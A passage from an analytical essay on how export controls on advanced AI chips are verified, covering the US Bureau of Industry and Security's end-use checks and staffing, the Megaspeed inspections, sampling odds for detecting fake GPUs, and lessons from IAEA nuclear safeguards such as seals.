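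If an owner keeps all the fakes in the closed boxes, f is zero among the items the inspector can reach, and the inspection will find no fakes however many the boxes contain. An inspector should therefore draw the sample from everything on the list and count a refusal as a failed check. The bureau's "unverified" rating partly does this, and officers often need it. In the Russia and Belarus audit, 94 of the 676 checks ended as unverified and only 38 as unfavourable.

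### Who inspects, and how many of them are there?

NVIDIA's staff, who know the hardware best, have inspected Megaspeed, but Megaspeed is NVIDIA's customer. In November 2026 Megaspeed, which says it takes export controls seriously, hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The law firm has a reputation to protect, but its client is the company being inspected. The census would be easier to trust if the firm published how it chose the sites, whether it opened every box and whether it switched on any of the hardware.

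Government officers have less of a conflict of interest. In June 2025, the bureau's agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The statement doesn't give the check's result, but the Justice Department afterwards took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

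The bureau has few of these officers. In July 2026 its enforcement unit had 299 positions and 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* by the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler (2026). Kessler told Congress that the unit had more cases and leads than it could handle, and asked for funding for 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. Axios (2025) had reported 12 overseas export control officers a year earlier, so the number abroad has roughly doubled if both figures count the same jobs.

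Some of these positions may be unfilled, though. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) released the same month, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost roughly 20% of its staff, and asked how many people had left the bureau. The bureau describes a "major ramp-up" of enforcement staff in 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Export control officers posted abroad did about 88% of them. If there were 12 officers for most of that year, each did about 135 checks, or more than two a week including travel. These checks covered every kind of controlled export. An officer on that schedule can read labels but would struggle to have coolers removed or servers started.

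The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the bureau selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification in the 2024 fiscal year, or about one in 10,000. Most of those exports were presumably ordinary goods that don't need inspection, so the rate for advanced chips may be much higher. More worryingly, 23 of the 642 verifications selected over five years never took place, and managers did not know this until the auditors told them.

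The selection isn't random either. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, one specialist looked for suspicious shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. Most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not know or use the bureau's guidelines. Choosing suspicious shipments is a sensible way to catch smugglers, but the sampling formula applies only to random draws, so favourable results from hand-picked checks would be weak evidence about unchecked shipments.

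The number of shipments worth checking is also growing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. For China, the bureau has considered licences for sales of NVIDIA's H200 case by case since January 2026, so an H200 may be in Shanghai legally but used by someone who isn't allowed to use it. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect the licence conditions to be hard to audit once the chips have arrived.

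For other countries, Tang and Tran's working group sees location checks mainly as a way to decide where to send scarce inspectors. A chip that stops responding, or responds from the wrong country, would be among the first to be inspected. With only 25 officials abroad, setting these priorities may be the most useful thing a location check could do.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked on a similar problem for decades. Its inspectors have to confirm that a country still holds the nuclear material it has declared. Reactor fuel comes in long bundles of rods called assemblies, and each assembly has an identification number. Inspectors count the assemblies and compare the numbers with the operator's records. They also measure the radiation from some of the assemblies, because a steel copy with the right number might otherwise pass.

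Seals and cameras save the inspectors from repeating all this at every visit. They can rely on the earlier count if a container's seal is intact and is the same one as before. They have to check that it is the same one because someone could break the original and fit another. The IAEA's traditional metal seals therefore have random scratches inside the cap, which the agency photographs before use and checks against the photograph when the seal comes back. The surface fingerprints on chip packages work on the same principle. Seals like the IAEA's are a practical example of the tamper-evident standard that Ansari recommends for chips.

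Scher and Thiergart's plan to count chips and then watch them follows the same sequence. Seals would work well on crated servers waiting for installation. An inspector who had opened and sealed Megaspeed's boxes once would not have needed to open them again. Seals are less suited to running servers, because every repair breaks the seal and someone has to return to fit a new one.

The comparison with nuclear fuel is weakest on size and numbers. A fuel assembly for a large power reactor typically weighs hundreds of kilograms and has to be moved by crane, and the reactor holds a few hundred of them. One person can carry a GPU module. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the new licensing policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, which counts only one model and one country. Fuel also gives off radiation whether or not its owner cooperates, while a chip has to be running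 to transmit any evidence about itself. IAEA inspectors have rights of access under agreements signed by the inspected country, whereas the bureau's officers depend on the host government's goodwill.

Chip inspectors have an easier job than nuclear inspectors in one respect, because they can miss more without serious consequences. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, but a handful of missing GPUs makes little difference to an AI programme. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a modest stock that could be combined with others for a large training run. If 5,000 chips in a declared stock of one million were fake, or 0.5%, inspectors who checked a random sample of 598 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, assuming the check was perfect.

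Even a small agency could check 598 chips. Drawing them at random from a million is much harder, because the chips are spread over many owners and countries, some of which will refuse entry. The sample also covers only declared chips. A smuggler who diverts a declared chip needs a dummy or a false number to account for it, and an inspector might find that substitute. If the chip was never declared, the smuggler doesn't need a substitute, and the inspector can't select the chip because it isn't in the records.
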